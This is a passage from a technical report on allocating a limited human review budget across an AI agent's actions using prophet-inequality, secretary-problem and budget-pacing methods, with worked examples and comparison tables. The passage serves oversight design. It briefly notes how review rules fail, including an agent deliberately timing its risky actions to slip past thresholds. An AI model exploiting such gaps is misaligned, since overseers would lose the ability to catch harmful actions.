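A fixed threshold on the example day has to deal with ties because there are only three possible values. A threshold just above 1 selects about ten actions and leaves 40 reviews unused, while one just below 1 selects about 100. Chawla and colleagues and Alaei both assume at first that there are no exact ties, then note that breaking ties at random removes the problem. Here the team reviews every severe action and each moderate one with a probability of about 44%, which selects 40 of the 90 moderate actions on average and brings the total to 50.

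The table compares this rule with two alternatives. Chawla and colleagues recommend the balanced rule, which here means reviewing about 37% of the moderate actions.

| Policy | Expected value for the day | Chance that a severe action arriving last gets a review |
|---|---|---|
| All severe, 44% of moderate | 227 | 48% |
| All severe, 37% of moderate (balanced rule) | 230 | 85% |
| All severe, 44% of moderate, with random skipping at Alaei's guaranteed rate | 207 | 86% |
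| Hindsight optimum | 240 | 100% |

The 44% rule collects about 95% of the hindsight optimum, but its losses are concentrated late in the day. On about half of all days, the team has no reviews left by the end, so a severe action at five o'clock is about as likely to run unchecked as to get a review. An agent whose jobs always run in the evening would get much less oversight than one that runs in the morning. Reviewing seven fewer moderate actions a day nearly fixes this and slightly raises the total collected. Random skipping protects late actions equally well but collects less, because the team sometimes skips a severe action while it still has reviews to spare.

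### Estimating the threshold from a log

To estimate the threshold for a budget of 50 reviews, the team computes v for every logged action, sorts the results and finds the value that the top 5% exceed. If the estimates of v are sound, the team doesn't need to know which actions were actually harmful, because the software scores every action whether or not anybody reviews it.

A short log makes the threshold uncertain. A log of 300 actions contains 27 moderate ones on average, give or take five. Scaled up to a day, that gives an estimate between about 73 and 107 moderate actions when the true average is 90. A team that estimates 73 will review 55% of the moderate actions, run out of reviews early and collect about 208, while a team that estimates 107 will review 37% and collect about 230. Overestimating the traffic therefore loses much less than underestimating it, so a team with a short log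 should set its threshold a little higher than its estimate implies.

Wang proves that, with a single review, one sample from each distribution is enough to get the same worst-case guarantee of one half as knowing the distributions fully. An agent that runs the same 50 steps every night comes close to this setting, since last night's run supplies one sample for each of tonight's steps. The team sets the threshold at the highest value in last night's log and reviews the first action tonight that exceeds it.

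In the proof, each step produces two values, and a coin flip determines which goes into the log and which arrives tonight. All the values are then ranked from highest to lowest. The prophet ends up with the value ranked j if that value arrives tonight and every higher one is in the log, which has probability 1/2ʲ. In the worst possible order, the team meets the lowest value above its threshold first, so it ends up with the value ranked j if the top j all arrive tonight and the next one down is in the log. That has probability 1/2ʲ⁺¹, half the prophet's. Because the two values from one step depend on the same coin flip, these probabilities change slightly once both values from some step have appeared in the ranking, but Wang shows that the result still holds.

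Wang shows that multiplying the threshold by any constant other than one destroys the guarantee, so the team can't add a safety margin. Suppose the team lowers the threshold by a tenth, and one early step is always worth exactly 1. The team will use its review on that step every night unless the previous night's log contained something bigger, and so will miss a rare, enormous value later on. With the unadjusted threshold, the step ties with its own sample, and breaking the tie with a coin toss saves the review for later steps half the time.

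More samples can weaken the guarantee if nobody recorded which distribution each one came from. Ezra (2024), in *Prophet Inequality from Samples*, considers a log with many samples from each distribution, mixed together without labels. Once there are enough of them, no algorithm can guarantee one half, because a team without labels can't pick out one sample from each distribution and apply Wang's rule to those. The proven loss is tiny, since the argument only rules out guarantees above 0.4997. Among rules that use the sample of a fixed rank as the threshold, the best guarantees 0.433, so the true limit lies between 0.433 and 0.4997. To avoid the problem, a team only has to log which agent, task and step produced each action.

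Gaps in the log weaken the guarantee more. Ezra cites a result by Gravin and colleagues for the case where each distribution appears in the log with probability p. The best possible guarantee is then p/(1 + p), or one third if half of the distributions are missing.

When all actions come from one distribution, the team can aim for 0.745 instead of one half, but it needs more data. According to *Prophet Inequality on I.I.D. Distributions* (Li, Wu and Wu, 2022), the number of samples must grow in proportion to the length of the stream, and with far fewer samples the guarantee is no better than with none. A day's log is therefore about the right size for planning a day. The paper also shows that knowing one well-chosen fact about the distribution, such as the value that a given share of actions exceeds, is enough to guarantee 0.67.

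### When the log misleads

A log is most likely to lack the severe actions. If one action in 100 is severe, a log of 300 actions will contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). If one in 1,000 is severe, it will contain none about 74% of the time. Both figures are optimistic because they treat actions as independent. If severe actions came ten at a time, in one session out of every 20, a log of six complete sessions would contain none about 74% of the time.

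How much this matters depends on how the software scores a severe action when one arrives. If it identifies the action as severe and values it at 20, a fixed threshold still works fairly well. Because the team expects nothing better than a moderate action, it reviews about 55% of moderate actions and collects about 208 instead of 227. If the estimates of v were also based on the same log, the software may score the unfamiliar action as routine. The team then reviews no severe actions and collects at most 50 that day.

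Decisions about the last few reviews are more sensitive to how many severe actions the log happens to contain, because the value of saving a review comes mostly from this rare class. If one action in every 100 is severe, a team should save its last review rather than use it on a moderate action when four or more actions are still to come. If the log happened to contain only one severe action in 300, the team would calculate that it should save the review only when ten or more were still to come. If the log contained none, the team would always use the review on a moderate action.

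A team can protect itself by planning for the highest rate consistent with the log. When a log of n actions contains none of some class, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 actions that is 1%, the true rate in the example. For classes much rarer than that, mandatory review is safer than a threshold.

A new model version causes a different problem, because the old log may no longer reflect how the agent behaves. Suppose an update doubles the number of moderate actions to 180 a day and leaves the severe ones unchanged. A team that keeps reviewing 44% of the moderate actions will use up its budget after about 555 actions and collect about 156, although the hindsight optimum is still 240. The Budget-Ratio policy does much better after this particular change because it stops reviewing moderate actions whenever fewer than 5.5 reviews are left for every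 100 actions, however many moderate ones there are. It would not help if the new version's harmful actions received the same risk scores as routine ones.

After an update, the team should start a new log and record the model version with every action, because extra samples can hurt when a log mixes versions without labels. At 1,000 actions a day, the team will have a usable estimate after a day or two of how common moderate actions are. Rare classes take longer. If a class makes up one action in 1,000, the team needs three days of traffic for a 95% chance of seeing one example. If it makes up one in 10,000, they need a month, and the vendor may have released another version by then.

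## Setting a threshold when values are unknown but the order is random

A team has no log it can trust on the first day after an update, or with an agent that nobody has run before. It can still set a threshold by using solutions to secretary problems, provided that the actions arrive in random order.

### The 1/e rule

In the basic secretary problem, a manager interviews n applicants in random order, can hire only one, and must decide on each before seeing the next. *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2008) starts with three applicants. Hiring at random gets the best one a third of the time. The manager can raise that to half by interviewing the first applicant without hiring, then hiring the second if they are better than the first, and otherwise hiring the third.

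With more applicants, the manager watches the first fraction c of them and then hires the first one who beats everyone so far. Suppose the best applicant comes at position i, after the observation phase. The manager is still free to hire them only if the best of the first i − 1 applicants was in the observation phase, which has probability cn/(i − 1). The best applicant is equally likely to be at any position, so the chance of success is

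c · (1/(cn) + 1/(cn + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)) ≈ c·ln(1/c).

This is largest when c = 1/e, or about 37%, where it also equals 1/e. No rule can guarantee more in a long stream. A team with one review would have a 37% chance of spending it on the most valuable action of the day, and would collect at least 37% of that action's value on average. The rule needs only a forecast of how many actions will come and a way to tell which of two actions is more valuable.

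### Kleinberg's rule for many reviews

Robert Kleinberg extended the idea to k choices in 2005. Qiao and Zhang (2025), in *Optimal k-Secretary with Logarithmic Memory*, explain how the algorithm works:

1. Split the stream in two at a random point near its middle. Tossing a coin for each expected action and counting the heads gives the length of the first part.
2. Run the whole procedure on the first part, with half the budget.
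3. When the first part ends, find its k/2-th most valuable action and use that value as the threshold for the second part.
4. Review every later action above the threshold until the reviews run out.

With 50 reviews, the threshold for the afternoon is the 25th-highest value of the morning. About 25 afternoon actions should exceed it, because the two halves are alike. The halving continues until the budget is down to one review, and the 1/e rule handles that last piece. If each split falls exactly in the middle, the day looks like this:

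| Actions | An action gets a review if it beats | Most reviews used by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–31 | everything so far, after watching about 11 | 1 |
| 32–62 | the best of the first 31 | 3 |
| 63–125 | the third-best of the first 62 | 6 |
| 126–250 | the sixth-best of the first 125 | 12 |
| 251–500 | the 12th-best of the first 250 | 25 |
| 501–1,000 | the 25th-best of the first 500 | 50 |

Kleinberg proved that this collects at least 1 − 5/√k of the hindsight optimum. For 50 reviews that is about 0.29, or 70 out of 240 on the example day. Albers and Ladewig (2019) point out in *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem* that the bound guarantees nothing for budgets of 24 or fewer and exceeds 1/e only for budgets of 63 or more.

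The rule does far better than the bound on the example day. With the actions in random order and ties broken at random, it selects about nine severe actions and 35 moderate ones for review, worth about 215 in total, or 90% of the hindsight optimum. The bound is low partly because it has to hold for every possible set of values, and partly because its constant of 5 is larger than necessary, though this matters little when k is in the thousands.

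Some loss is unavoidable. Qiao and Zhang give the example of k equally valuable items among worthless ones. With 50 valuable actions, the morning contains 25 on average, give or take about 3.5. If it contains 29, the rule allows review of only 25, and only 21 are left for the afternoon. Kleinberg also proved that every rule loses a share of at least order 1/√k in the worst case.

Two simpler rules use a single observation phase. Babaioff and colleagues' rule lists the k best values from the first 37% of the stream. It then accepts any item that beats the lowest value still on the list, and removes that value. Albers and Ladewig's rule uses one fixed threshold. For 50 choices, it skips the first 15.4% of the stream and then accepts any item that beats the ninth-best one seen there. The averages in the table are approximate.

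| Rule | Proved share with 50 reviews | Average value on the example day | Opening actions that always run unreviewed | Severe actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babaioff and colleagues | 0.37 | 160 | 368 | 3.7 |
| Albers and Ladewig | 0.71 | 185 | 154 | 1.5 |
| Kleinberg | 0.29 | 215 | 11 | 0.1 |

Of the three rules, Kleinberg's has the weakest proved bound but gives the best result. Albers and Ladewig's threshold depends on only nine early actions, so the number of later actions that exceed it varies widely, at about 50, give or take 18. On many days the reviews run out early. A team choosing between rules should simulate them on plausible traffic rather than rank them by their proved bounds.

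### Reviews that take different amounts of time

If the team counts its budget in minutes, each action has a length as well as a value, and the problem becomes the knapsack secretary problem. The first algorithm for it guaranteed 1/(10e) of the hindsight optimum, or under 4%. *The Knapsack Secretary Problem is Strictly Harder Than the Secretary Problem* (Balkanski, Chatzitheodorou and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current guarantee, 1/5.59, or about 18%. Its algorithm only observes in the first phase, then in the second takes the first item more valuable than any it observed, regardless of its length. If no such item arrives, the algorithm moves to a third phase, where it ignores items that need more than half the capacity and selects from the rest by value per unit of size, which here is harm averted per minute of review.

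The guarantee is low because one long review can compete with many short ones. Suppose a team has 250 minutes, and reading a proposed database migration would take all of them. If the team spends three minutes on anything else first, it can't finish the migration. If it saves its time and no migration comes, that time goes unused. *Knapsack Secretary is not 1/e-Competitive* (Garbea, Patel and Pountourakis, 2026) builds its hard cases from this dilemma and shows that no algorithm can guarantee more than 0.36437, slightly less than 1/e. Balkanski and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm can guarantee 1/e.

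Klimm and Knaack (2025), in *Generalized Assignment and Knapsack Problems in the Random-Order Model*, do reach 1/e when the algorithm may take part of an item for part of its value. Partial review is rarely suitable, since the dangerous line of a migration may be in the half that nobody read. Setting aside separate time for very long reviews is more practical. If the remaining reviews take roughly equal time, the team is again choosing k actions, with the much better guarantees above. The team will still have to estimate how long each review will take, whereas the theory assumes that an item's size is known on arrival.

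### What an observation phase costs

An agent's actions take effect while the team is still only observing, whereas a manager who passes over the first 37% of applicants loses only the chance to hire them. Under the single-choice rule, about 368 of the day's 1,000 actions go unreviewed before the team reviews anything, including 3.7 of the ten severe ones on average. The guarantees already count this as lost value, but they don't show that the loss always falls in the same hours. A team would find it hard to justify to a customer leaving every morning unprotected to set a threshold for the afternoon.

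The team can avoid most of this by setting a threshold before the day starts, using scores for actions in an old log or for actions the agent proposes in a sandbox. *Competitive Analysis with a Sample and the Secretary Problem* (2019) calculates how much past items improve the guarantee for a single choice, when h past items and n new ones are a random split of one pool. The guarantee is e^(−e^(−h/n)) for logs up to about 57% of the stream's length. For a stream of 1,000 actions, it rises from 0.37 with no log to 0.40 with 100 logged actions and 0.55 with 500. Once the log is as long as the stream, the guarantee is about 0.63.

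A sandbox log is a fair sample only if the agent's tasks and permissions there are similar to those in production. An agent without production credentials may never propose deleting a production database, so the log would lack the kind of action the team most needs to plan for.

### From no samples to full knowledge

The same question has a more precise answer when all values are independent draws from one distribution, a case that connects the secretary problem to prophet inequalities. *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2018) compares the value of a single choice with the expected maximum.

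| Samples before a stream of n values | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|
| None, or a vanishing share of n | 1/e ≈ 0.368 |
| About n | between 0.632 and 0.693 |
| On the order of n² | 0.745, the same as knowing the distribution |

The first row is surprising because exact values seem to give the team more information than ranks do. The proof shows that for any rule there is a set of values so far apart that the rule's decisions depend almost entirely on whether the current value is the highest yet, which reduces the problem to the secretary problem. A few samples don't help, because a rule could always get as many by skipping a small fraction of the stream.

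The method for the second row needs no observation phase. The team takes n − 1 logged values and reviews the first action if its value is higher than all of them. If it isn't, the team adds that value to the collection, removes one value at random, and compares the next action's value with the new maximum. This makes each comparison as good as a comparison with n − 1 fresh samples.

At 1,000 actions a day, n² samples would take almost three years to collect. Later work, which Li, Wu and Wu discuss, reaches 0.745 with a number of samples proportional to n. One day's log provides n samples, which is not quite enough, since no rule with n samples can guarantee more than 0.693.

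### When the order is not random

All the secretary guarantees depend on random order, and agent traffic departs from it in several ways. For example, if valuable actions are half as common in the morning as in the afternoon, Albers and Ladewig's rule, which sets its threshold from the first 154 actions, sets it too low. About 78 later actions exceed the threshold, and the 50 reviews run out roughly three-quarters of the way through the day, when the traffic is most dangerous.

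Many tasks also put their riskiest step last, because an agent reads files and edits code before it deploys anything. Such a session resembles the hardest case in the theory. *The Secretary Problem with a Stochastic Precursor* (2026) uses sequences that rise step by step and then drop to zero at an unknown point. On these sequences, no rule can pick the highest value with a probability above 1/n, the same as stopping at random. If a team has one review for a 50-step session in which risk keeps rising and follows the 1/e rule, it watches the first 18 steps and reviews step 19, so the deployment at step 50 runs unchecked. A team that knows where the risky steps come should save its review for them.

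The problem is milder across a whole day if sessions overlap, because 20 sessions that start at scattered times also have scattered last steps. A team can encourage this by randomising the start times of independent jobs, although it can't shuffle the steps within a job. It can also check its log for signs that the order isn't random. If 200 severe actions arrived independently and in random order, about 100, give or take seven, would fall in the first half of the day. Severe actions from the same session tend to come together, so it is safer to count sessions instead of actions.

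Agents also choose the order of their actions. An agent might do all its risky cleanup first, for innocent reasons. If the ten severe actions of the example day arrived first, Albers and Ladewig's rule would miss all of them and set its threshold at the ninth most severe. No later action would exceed that threshold, so the team would end the day with all 50 reviews unused. Kleinberg's rule would also miss the ten, but because it keeps updating its threshold, it would then review about 17 moderate actions. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) notes that most secretary algorithms are not robust to even small adversarial changes in the order, so an agent that times its actions deliberately could do much more damage.

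A team that doubts the random-order assumption does best to watch its logs, keep updating the threshold, and save some reviews for the end of the day.

### Scores in place of values

Secretary theory also assumes that the decision-maker sees the value of every item, even those it passes over. An overseer sees only a score for each action, so watching 368 actions shows how the scores are distributed but reveals little about whether they are right.

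The rules of Kleinberg and of Albers and Ladewig only compare items, so their guarantees hold for the value of the reviews if the score ranks actions by that value. If the score ranks some severe actions among the routine ones, the guarantees apply only to the total score of the reviewed actions. A rule could then reach 90% of the best possible total score while the team reviews none of the most harmful actions.

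Research on secretary problems with predictions is closer to the overseer's situation. Each applicant has a predicted value in advance, just as an agent's plan might give a risk estimate for each step. When applicants arrive in random order, the algorithm in *The Secretary Problem with Predictions and a Chosen Order* (2026) guarantees a fraction of the optimum equal to the larger of 0.221 and (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), where ε is the prediction error. An error of 10% gives 0.82, and the guarantee never falls below 0.221, however bad the predictions are. *The Secretary Problem with Predictions* (2023) shows that no algorithm can guarantee the full 1/e regardless of prediction error and also come close to the optimum whenever the predictions are nearly right.

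These algorithms can recover from bad predictions only because each interview reveals the applicant's true value, so they can stop using the predictions when the two don't match. A team overseeing an AI agent can check an action's score only by reviewing the action, which uses up part of its review budget.

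## Pacing the budget when traffic shifts

A threshold based on last month's log or this morning's actions is wrong once traffic changes. A team can instead use pacing, which means adjusting the threshold continually as the budget is spent. Advertising platforms do this for customers with daily budgets, who can't know which searches will come later in the day. Pacing rules assume that an action's estimated value v is known when the action arrives and that only future actions are unknown.

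### The price rule

Balseiro and colleagues study a family of pacing rules, one of which fits in two lines. The team keeps a price λ, and for each action it

1. reviews the action if v ≥ λ and reviews remain, and
2. sets λ to max(0, λ + η(x − B/T)), where x is 1 if the action was worth at least λ and 0 otherwise.

The price is a running estimate of the shadow price, which a team that knew the distribution could calculate in advance. Each review raises the estimate, and each unreviewed action lowers it slightly. The step size η controls how much it changes each time.

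The rule works because any price gives an upper limit on the hindsight optimum. At a price of λ, the best B reviews are worth at most B·λ plus the total amount by which the day's values exceed λ. On the example day, with ten severe actions worth 20 and 90 moderate ones worth 1, this limit is 250 at a price of 0.8, 240 at a price of 1 and 256 at a price of 1.4. The lowest limit, 240, is the hindsight optimum. At 0.8, more actions are worth the price than the budget of 50 can cover, so raising the price lowers the limit. At 1.4, only ten actions are worth the price, so reducing the price lowers the limit. The update makes the same corrections one action at a time.

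Suppose the rule uses η = 0.4 and B/T = 0.05, with a starting price of 0.80. Each review then raises the price by 0.38, and each unreviewed action lowers it by 0.02.

| Action | Value | Price on arrival | Review? | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 | no | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.78 | yes | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.16 | no | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.14 | no | 1.12 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.12 | yes | 1.50 |
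| 6 | 1 | 1.50 | no | 1.48 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1.48 | no | 1.46 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.46 | no | 1.44 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 1.44 | no | 1.42 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.42 | no | 1.40 |

This busy stretch has five actions that are valuable to review, where the team would expect one. The team reviews the severe action and one moderate one, then skips the other moderate ones because it has used more of its budget than planned by this point. After 20 more unreviewed actions, the review threshold is back at 1, and the team starts reviewing moderate actions again.

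Over an ordinary day with actions in random order, the price stays near 1 and the rule collects about 237 of the 240. It does about as well if a new model version doubles the number of moderate actions, a change that cut the total for the fixed tie-handling rule to 156. It also works when all ten severe actions come first. The team reviews all ten, the price climbs to 4.6, and 180 unreviewed actions later it is back at 1. The price rule recovers because it keeps updating, whereas Balseiro and colleagues point out that methods that base most of their decisions on the first few requests can do badly if someone tampers with those requests.

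### How fast the price should move

Adding up the updates gives a useful relation. As long as the budget lasts, after t actions,

reviews used ≤ t·B/T + (current price − starting price)/η,

with equality if the price has never been cut off at zero. The price therefore shows how far ahead of schedule the team is. A poor starting price does little damage: starting at 0 instead of 0.8, with η = 0.4, puts the team about two reviews further ahead.

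If the step size is too small, the price reacts too late. With η = 0.01 and a starting price of 0.8, the team reviews nearly every valuable action for the first 400 or so, runs out of reviews after about 600, and collects a total of roughly 165. If the step size is too large, the price overshoots in both directions. With η = 4, it falls by 0.2 after every unreviewed action, so it can drop from 1 to 0 in five actions. When the price is zero, the team reviews whatever action comes next, which is usually routine, and the day's total is about 215.

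Harm from agents can vary a thousandfold, and a fixed step handles that range badly. A step small enough to tell moderate actions from routine ones needs about 50 reviews to raise the price from 1 to 20. Balseiro and colleagues also cover a version that multiplies the price by e^(η(x − B/T)) instead of adding to it. With η = 0.4, each review raises the price by 46% and each unreviewed action lowers it by 2%. This version behaves much like the additive one near a price of 1, but it goes from 1 to 20 in about eight reviews.

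A faster climb isn't always better. If the day opens with 50 severe actions, the adding version reviews all of them, which is the best possible use of the budget. The multiplying version reviews 11 and saves the rest of its budget. Saving would be right if worse actions were coming, but neither version has information about later actions.

### The guarantee for steady traffic

Balseiro and colleagues prove that when actions are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the price rule's regret against the hindsight optimum grows no faster than √T, provided that η shrinks like 1/√T and the budget grows in proportion to T. No policy can improve on that rate in general, because for every T there is some distribution on which even a policy that knows the distribution has regret of order √T. The Budget-Ratio policy's constant regret is consistent with this, because its constant depends on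 the distribution, and the distribution that forces √T regret changes with T.

The result is uninformative for one team's day. With B/T = 0.05, the bound is (21√T + 20) times the largest possible value of a review, or 684 times that value for T = 1,000, while the team's 50 reviews can be worth at most 50 times that value. If the team keeps reviewing 5% of actions, the bound only drops below the most those reviews could be worth after about 177,000 actions, nearly six months of traffic. The step size η that minimises the bound is also a poor choice in practice. In the example it is about 12, which collects roughly 205. A team should choose η by replaying its log instead.

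The same paper extends the guarantee to unsteady traffic. If someone tampers with r of the actions, the extra loss is at most of order r times the largest value. Correlation between neighbouring actions adds only a logarithmic factor, as long as it fades quickly. If traffic follows a pattern that repeats every q actions in a stream of T actions, the regret is of order √(qT), which is small only when the stream contains many repetitions. A daily rhythm is therefore harmless to a team with a monthly budget that it can move freely between days. Most teams can't do that, because reviewer hours left unused on Monday can't be used on Friday. If the budget covers a single day, the cycle is as long as the stream, so the bound is of order T and guarantees nothing useful.

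### The spend-or-save dilemma

Suppose 50 actions worth 1 each arrive in the morning. In the afternoon, either 50 actions worth 20 each arrive or nothing of value does, and the team can't tell in the morning which will happen. The team has 50 reviews and uses a share s of them before noon.

- If the afternoon is empty, the team collects 50s out of a possible 50, a share of s.
- If the severe actions come, it collects 50s + 1,000(1 − s) out of 1,000, a share of 1 − 0.95s.

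Raising s improves one result and worsens the other. The two are equal at s = 1/1.95, where the team spends about 26 reviews in the morning and gets 51% of the hindsight optimum in both cases. No plan, even a randomised one, can guarantee more, because both results depend only on the average number of reviews spent before noon.

Even a moderate contrast between morning and afternoon can cause losses. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021) gives an example in which spending in the second half is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as in the first. Whatever the player does, they lose at least a third of the optimum at least half the time.

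Knowing the probability p of a severe afternoon would help the team a great deal. A saved review is worth 20p on average, so the team should save its reviews whenever p is above 5%. Better estimates of v can't resolve the dilemma, because the team already knows the value of every action it has seen.

### Guarantees for the worst order

For arbitrary streams, Balseiro and colleagues prove that the price rule guarantees a share B/T of the hindsight optimum as the stream grows long. In the example that share is 5%, which reviewing a random 5% of actions also achieves on average. No policy can guarantee a larger share without further assumptions, even when every review uses the same amount of budget. Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer (2023), in *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks*, guarantee the same share of the best fixed policy's total when the decision-maker sees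 values only after deciding.

A range for the values makes a better guarantee possible. Chakrabarty, Zhou and Lukose, in *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems*, assume that every value lies between known limits L and U and that each item uses only a small part of the budget. When a share z of the budget is gone, their policy accepts an item only if its value per unit of cost is at least

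Ψ(z) = (Ue/L)^z · (L/e).

The threshold depends only on how much of the budget is left, not on the time of day. It starts below L, so the team reviews everything at first, and it reaches U just as the team uses its last review.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose the day ends with a share Z of the budget spent. Every action the team passed over was worth less than Ψ(Z), so B of them would have been worth less than B·Ψ(Z) in total. Each action the team reviewed was worth at least the threshold at the time, or at least L when the threshold was below L. Adding these minimum values from z = 0 to Z gives B·Ψ(Z)/(1 + ln(U/L)). The policy therefore collects at least 1/(1 + ln(U/L)) of the hindsight optimum, and the ratio only improves if a reviewed action was worth more than the minimum. Chakrabarty and colleagues also show that no policy can guarantee more than 1/ln(U/L).

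In the example L is 0.01 and U is 20, so the guarantee is about 12%. The first six reviews go to whatever arrives, the next 27 to moderate or severe actions, and the last 17 to severe actions only. A team can set U generously because the guarantee depends on a logarithm, so raising U from 20 to 200 lowers the guarantee only from 12% to 9%. Without an upper limit, no deterministic policy has any guarantee, because an action that arrives after the last review is spent might be worth any amount.

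Knowing the exact values that actions can take is better than knowing only their range. Balseiro and colleagues cite a result by Ball and Queyranne that if there are only n possible values, a policy can secure at least 1/n of the optimum whatever the budget. If a team ignores routine actions, it gives up at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 and has only two values left to consider. It can then review every severe action and at most 26 moderate ones. This is the same split as in the dilemma and secures the same 51%.

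The table compares these policies on three streams. The exponential threshold uses L = 0.01 and U = 20.

| Policy | Guaranteed share | Ordinary day, random order | 1,000 moderate actions | 950 moderate actions, then 50 severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 5% | 15 | 50 | 98 |
| Price rule (η = 0.4) | 5% | 237 | 50 | 88 |
| Exponential threshold | 12% | 225 | 33 | 373 |
| At most 26 moderate reviews | 51% | 226 | 26 | 506 |
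| Hindsight optimum | 100% | 240 | 50 | 1,000 |

The price rule is the best of these on an ordinary day but does worse than chance on the last stream, because only two reviews are left when the severe actions start. Capping moderate reviews loses 11 points on an ordinary day but collects more than five times as much as the price rule on the last stream. That tradeoff looks worthwhile for a team whose agents might produce a burst of severe actions.

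These methods usually do far better on real data than their guaranteed shares. In a later version of the exponential-threshold paper, with the same title, Zhou, Chakrabarty and Lukose (2008) report more than 90% of the hindsight optimum on advertising auctions, after tuning the parameters and adding an adjustment called sniping. Zhou and Naroditskiy, in *An Algorithm for Stochastic Multiple-Choice Knapsack Problem and Keywords Bidding*, built the threshold from historical data instead and reached about 99% on a real bidding dataset. An agent team shouldn't expect to match these figures, because both come from advertising, where the most valuable click is rarely worth thousands of ordinary ones.

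### Budgets that refill

Some review budgets grow during the day, such as when a second shift starts or a reviewer finishes other work. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) studies budgets that regain at least β in each round when the decision-maker spends nothing. Its worst-case guarantee is (β + ρ)/(1 + β) of what the best fixed strategy would collect with no budget limit, where ρ is the starting budget divided by the number of rounds, T.

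With ρ = 0.05 and one extra review for every 50 actions that run unreviewed, β is 0.02 and the guaranteed share rises from 5% to 6.9%. If nearly the whole budget arrives gradually, at β = 0.05, the guaranteed share is about 4.8%, so in the worst case a team loses very little by receiving its reviews through the day instead of all at once. When actions are drawn independently from one distribution, the regret is again of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

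### Following a spending plan

Most teams know something about the traffic to come. They may know that deployments run after four o'clock, or that a batch of payments goes out on Fridays. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) uses such knowledge in a spending plan, which sets an expected spend B_t for each round, with the amounts adding up to the total budget B. According to the paper, Meta and Google typically give advertisers predicted plans of this kind.

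The plan changes one term of the price rule, so the update becomes λ + η(x − B_t). The price now rises when the team reviews a larger share of actions than planned for that part of the day. To build a plan, a team can take the best 50 actions from each past day, average how many fell in each hour, and divide each average by the number of actions it expects in that hour. If it expects 60 actions between four and five o'clock and wants to review 12 of them, B_t is 0.2 during that hour.

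In the stream that ends with 50 severe actions, a team that expects them might plan ten reviews for the first 950 actions and 40 for the rest. With η = 0.4, it collects about 790 instead of 88. If the last 50 actions turn out to be moderate, it still collects about 50, the most possible, because the price lets it catch up. But if the final hour is empty, it collects only about 11 when it could have collected 50. A plan commits the team to either spending early or saving, so it helps as often as the forecast is right.

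This is also how Stradi and colleagues get around the impossibility result. They compare their method with the best policy that keeps to the plan in every round, on average, rather than with full hindsight. Regret is then of order √T/ρ_min, up to logarithmic factors, however the traffic changes, where ρ_min is the smallest amount the plan allots to any round. The analysis assumes that the budget grows in proportion to T. A plan with very quiet hours has a tiny ρ_min, which makes the bound useless, so they add a variant whose regret is of order T^(3/4) for any plan. Neither bound is informative for one day of 1,000 actions. Even with the most even plan, the first bound is √1,000/0.05, or 632, before any constants.

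### Policies that stay near the plan

Requiring a policy to keep to a plan in every round is strict, since a sensible policy may review five risky steps in a row and then nothing for an hour. Stradi and colleagues allow such deviations, but their loss grows with the sum of all of them. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more forgiving measure, D, which is the largest gap at any moment between the policy's total spending since the start of the day and the planned total. If the plan is half a review per action, a policy that reviews every second action deviates from it every time, but its total is never more than half a review away from the planned total.

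Their benchmark is the best of F candidate policies whose spending stays within D of the plan. When values are visible on arrival, they achieve regret of order D√(log F), which doesn't grow with the length of the stream.

In the simplest example, balls alternate between red and blue, and a player may pick up half of them. For a review team, this is like payments and deployments alternating when the team can review only half of them. The team wants to do nearly as well as the better of two policies, "review every payment" and "review every deployment", without knowing in advance which will be better. An ordinary price rule penalises the team for departing from the fixed plan, even though the team is being compared with the two policies. The new algorithm measures lost value and excess spending against the same mixture of the two policies. For each action, it then picks the share to review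 that minimises the worst combination of lost value and excess spending. The loss stays below a constant however long the stream runs. If payments and deployments come in alternating runs of length D, the loss is of order D.

Braverman and colleagues also prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose one candidate policy uses 40 reviews by noon and another uses 10, and both use 50 by the end of the day. Each review is worth 10 in the morning and either 20 or nothing in the afternoon. A team that also has 50 reviews and uses m of them by noon trails the first policy by 400 − 10m if afternoon reviews are worth nothing, and the second by 10m − 100 if they are worth 20. These shortfalls add up to 300, so at least one must be 150 or more. In general, the unavoidable loss is a quarter of the gap between the two policies' spending, times the largest value a review can have.

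A team that can forecast its daily load can easily measure D by replaying its log under each candidate policy and noting the largest gap between reviews used and reviews planned. With two candidates, D = 5 and the paper's explicit constants, the loss is at most about 20 times the largest value, or 400 in the example, which is more than the 240 available in one day. Over 30 such days the optimum is 7,200, and the limit is still 400 if the candidates stay within five reviews of the plan all month. The price rule's bound for the same month is about 73,000. Better forecasts reduce D, and going from two candidates to 100 multiplies the part of the bound that depends on F by only 2.6.

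Two assumptions limit how far a review team can apply this result. The bound assumes fractional decisions, in which the algorithm may review 30% of an action for 30% of its value. That makes sense for a batch of similar emails, where a person can check three in ten, but not for a single database command. When the team has to decide yes or no, it can review the action with a probability equal to the fraction, which adds a loss of order √B. At 95% confidence, the explicit terms come to about 4,450 over the month in the example, far more than the 400. The bound also assumes a limit on value per unit of budget. If the budget is counted in reviews, this only means that severity has a maximum. If it is counted in minutes, a ten-second check that prevents a disaster can break the assumption, so it is better to always review such actions, outside the pacing rule.

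Braverman and colleagues also cover the case where the decision-maker learns an action's value only after deciding on it. This adds a term of order √(T log F) to the regret, and the result still requires the true value of every action to eventually become known, including those nobody reviewed.

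## Learning the value of reviews while spending them

A team reviewing a new agent lacks the value estimates that pacing rules rely on. It has to learn them from trial reviews, which use the same budget as the reviews that prevent harm.

### Bandits with knapsacks

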